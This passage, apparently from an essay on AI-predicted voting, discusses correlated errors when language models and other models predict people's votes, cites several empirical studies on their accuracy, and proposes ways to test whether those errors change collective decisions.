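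Virtual voters are likely to share errors because their models have so much in common. In the food system, all the models use the same seven features, so every model misses any important difference between recipients that those features leave out. Sharing data between models can have a similar effect. Noothigattu and colleagues mention later work that predicted Moral Machine answers more accurately by assuming that voters' coefficients come from a common distribution. This assumption pulls the estimates for people with few answers towards the average voter. It improves the typical prediction, but the errors for people with unusual views may all be in the same direction.

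### Votes predicted by language models

Language models can make shared errors more likely, since one model may predict everyone's votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested such predictions using 8,719 choices between policies, made by 267 people during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half of the participants and predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and several others were right about 70% of the time. These are small or older models, so current ones may do better.

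All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without. Balancing the groups in the training data did not remove these gaps. A single φ for all voters would miss these differences. The predictions depend only on a person's details, so two people with the same details get the same predicted choice even if they disagree.

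Overall totals were easier to predict than individual choices. Gudiño-Rosero measured each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, which is similar to a Borda count. Win rates from a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised the share explained to about 75%. Some errors evidently cancelled out, but the result doesn't show how much of the remaining error the voters shared.

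*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found a similar contrast in a much larger study of more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections. The simulated choices matched the real ones 84.5% of the time in US national elections. They matched only 5.7% of the time in a vote on how to spend a city budget in Aarau, Switzerland, where people chose from many projects, and 28% of the time in a survey held before that vote.

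The collective results matched much better. Agreement averaged 69.9% under two rules designed to represent groups in proportion to their size, and was lower under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The difference remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects. So the choice of rule can also matter when the errors come from language models, although this comparison doesn't include Borda or the majority-consistent rules.

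The language models were also less consistent than people when the ballot format changed. People's choices agreed across formats 97.1% of the time, versus 74.3% for GPT-4o mini. Part of the error therefore depends on the ballot format, whereas a Mallows model assumes that errors scatter around one ranking in the same way each time.

The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, uses a voting rule from the family in Kahng and colleagues' negative theorem. It drafts statements that a group with different opinions might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). In tests, this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

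The theorem is not a strong objection to this design, because it concerns large numbers of voters and the machine works with small groups. The group members also have the final say. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the machine uses predicted rankings to pick the best of 16 drafts, and the members then rank four statements picked this way. However, they never see a good draft if the predictions wrongly eliminate it.

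The voting rule matters less when voters mostly agree. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) inferred reward models for simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and these models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly. Juries from a single century tended to choose the same answer whether the rule was plurality, Borda, Copeland or a form of instant-runoff voting. The results suggest that the rule may matter more for juries that mix centuries.

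Average accuracies like these, or the 90% in the food system, can't show whether errors follow the Mallows pattern. A direct test would be to ask voters to rank a list of candidates in full, then train many models on different samples of their pairwise answers. Under Mallows, each pair of neighbours in a voter's true ranking would swap equally often across the models, whereas with normally distributed errors, most swaps would be between candidates with similar scores. Comparing errors across voters would also show how strongly the errors are correlated.

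Testing the outcome may be more useful to someone who only wants the right decision. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a good representative needn't copy everything a person would say, as long as the group's decision is equally good for its members. The food organisation could apply this standard by asking all its voters to rank the recipients for a sample of donations and checking whether the system would have made the same choices. Unlike the average accuracy on pairs, this would reveal shared errors that change who gets the food. *Habermolt* (2026) warns that without such checks, people may not notice that their AI representatives are misrepresenting them.
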